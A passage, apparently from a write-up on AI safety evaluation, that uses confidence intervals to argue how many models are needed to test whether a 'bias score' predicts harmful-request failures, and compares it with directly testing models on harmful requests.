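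Refuting claim (b) takes many models, because a small study can find no correlation even when one exists. If five models gave a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.88 to 0.88, which rules out almost nothing. With 29 independent models it would run from −0.37 to 0.37, and with 85 from −0.21 to 0.21. Of these, only the 85-model result would justify saying that the bias score has little practical value, because even with a correlation of 0.21, a buyer using the score to choose between two models would pick the safer one just 57% of the time.

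Even if bias scores predicted failures, they would have to do so better than a simpler method, which is to send each model a few harmful requests and count how often it fails. Suppose models fail 10% of the time on average and their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The results of a direct test with 50 requests per model would have a correlation of about 0.97 with the true rates for requests of that kind, which no bias score is likely to match. The shopping test would be worth using only if direct testing was impossible, or if it predicted how models respond to new kinds of attack that the direct test left out.
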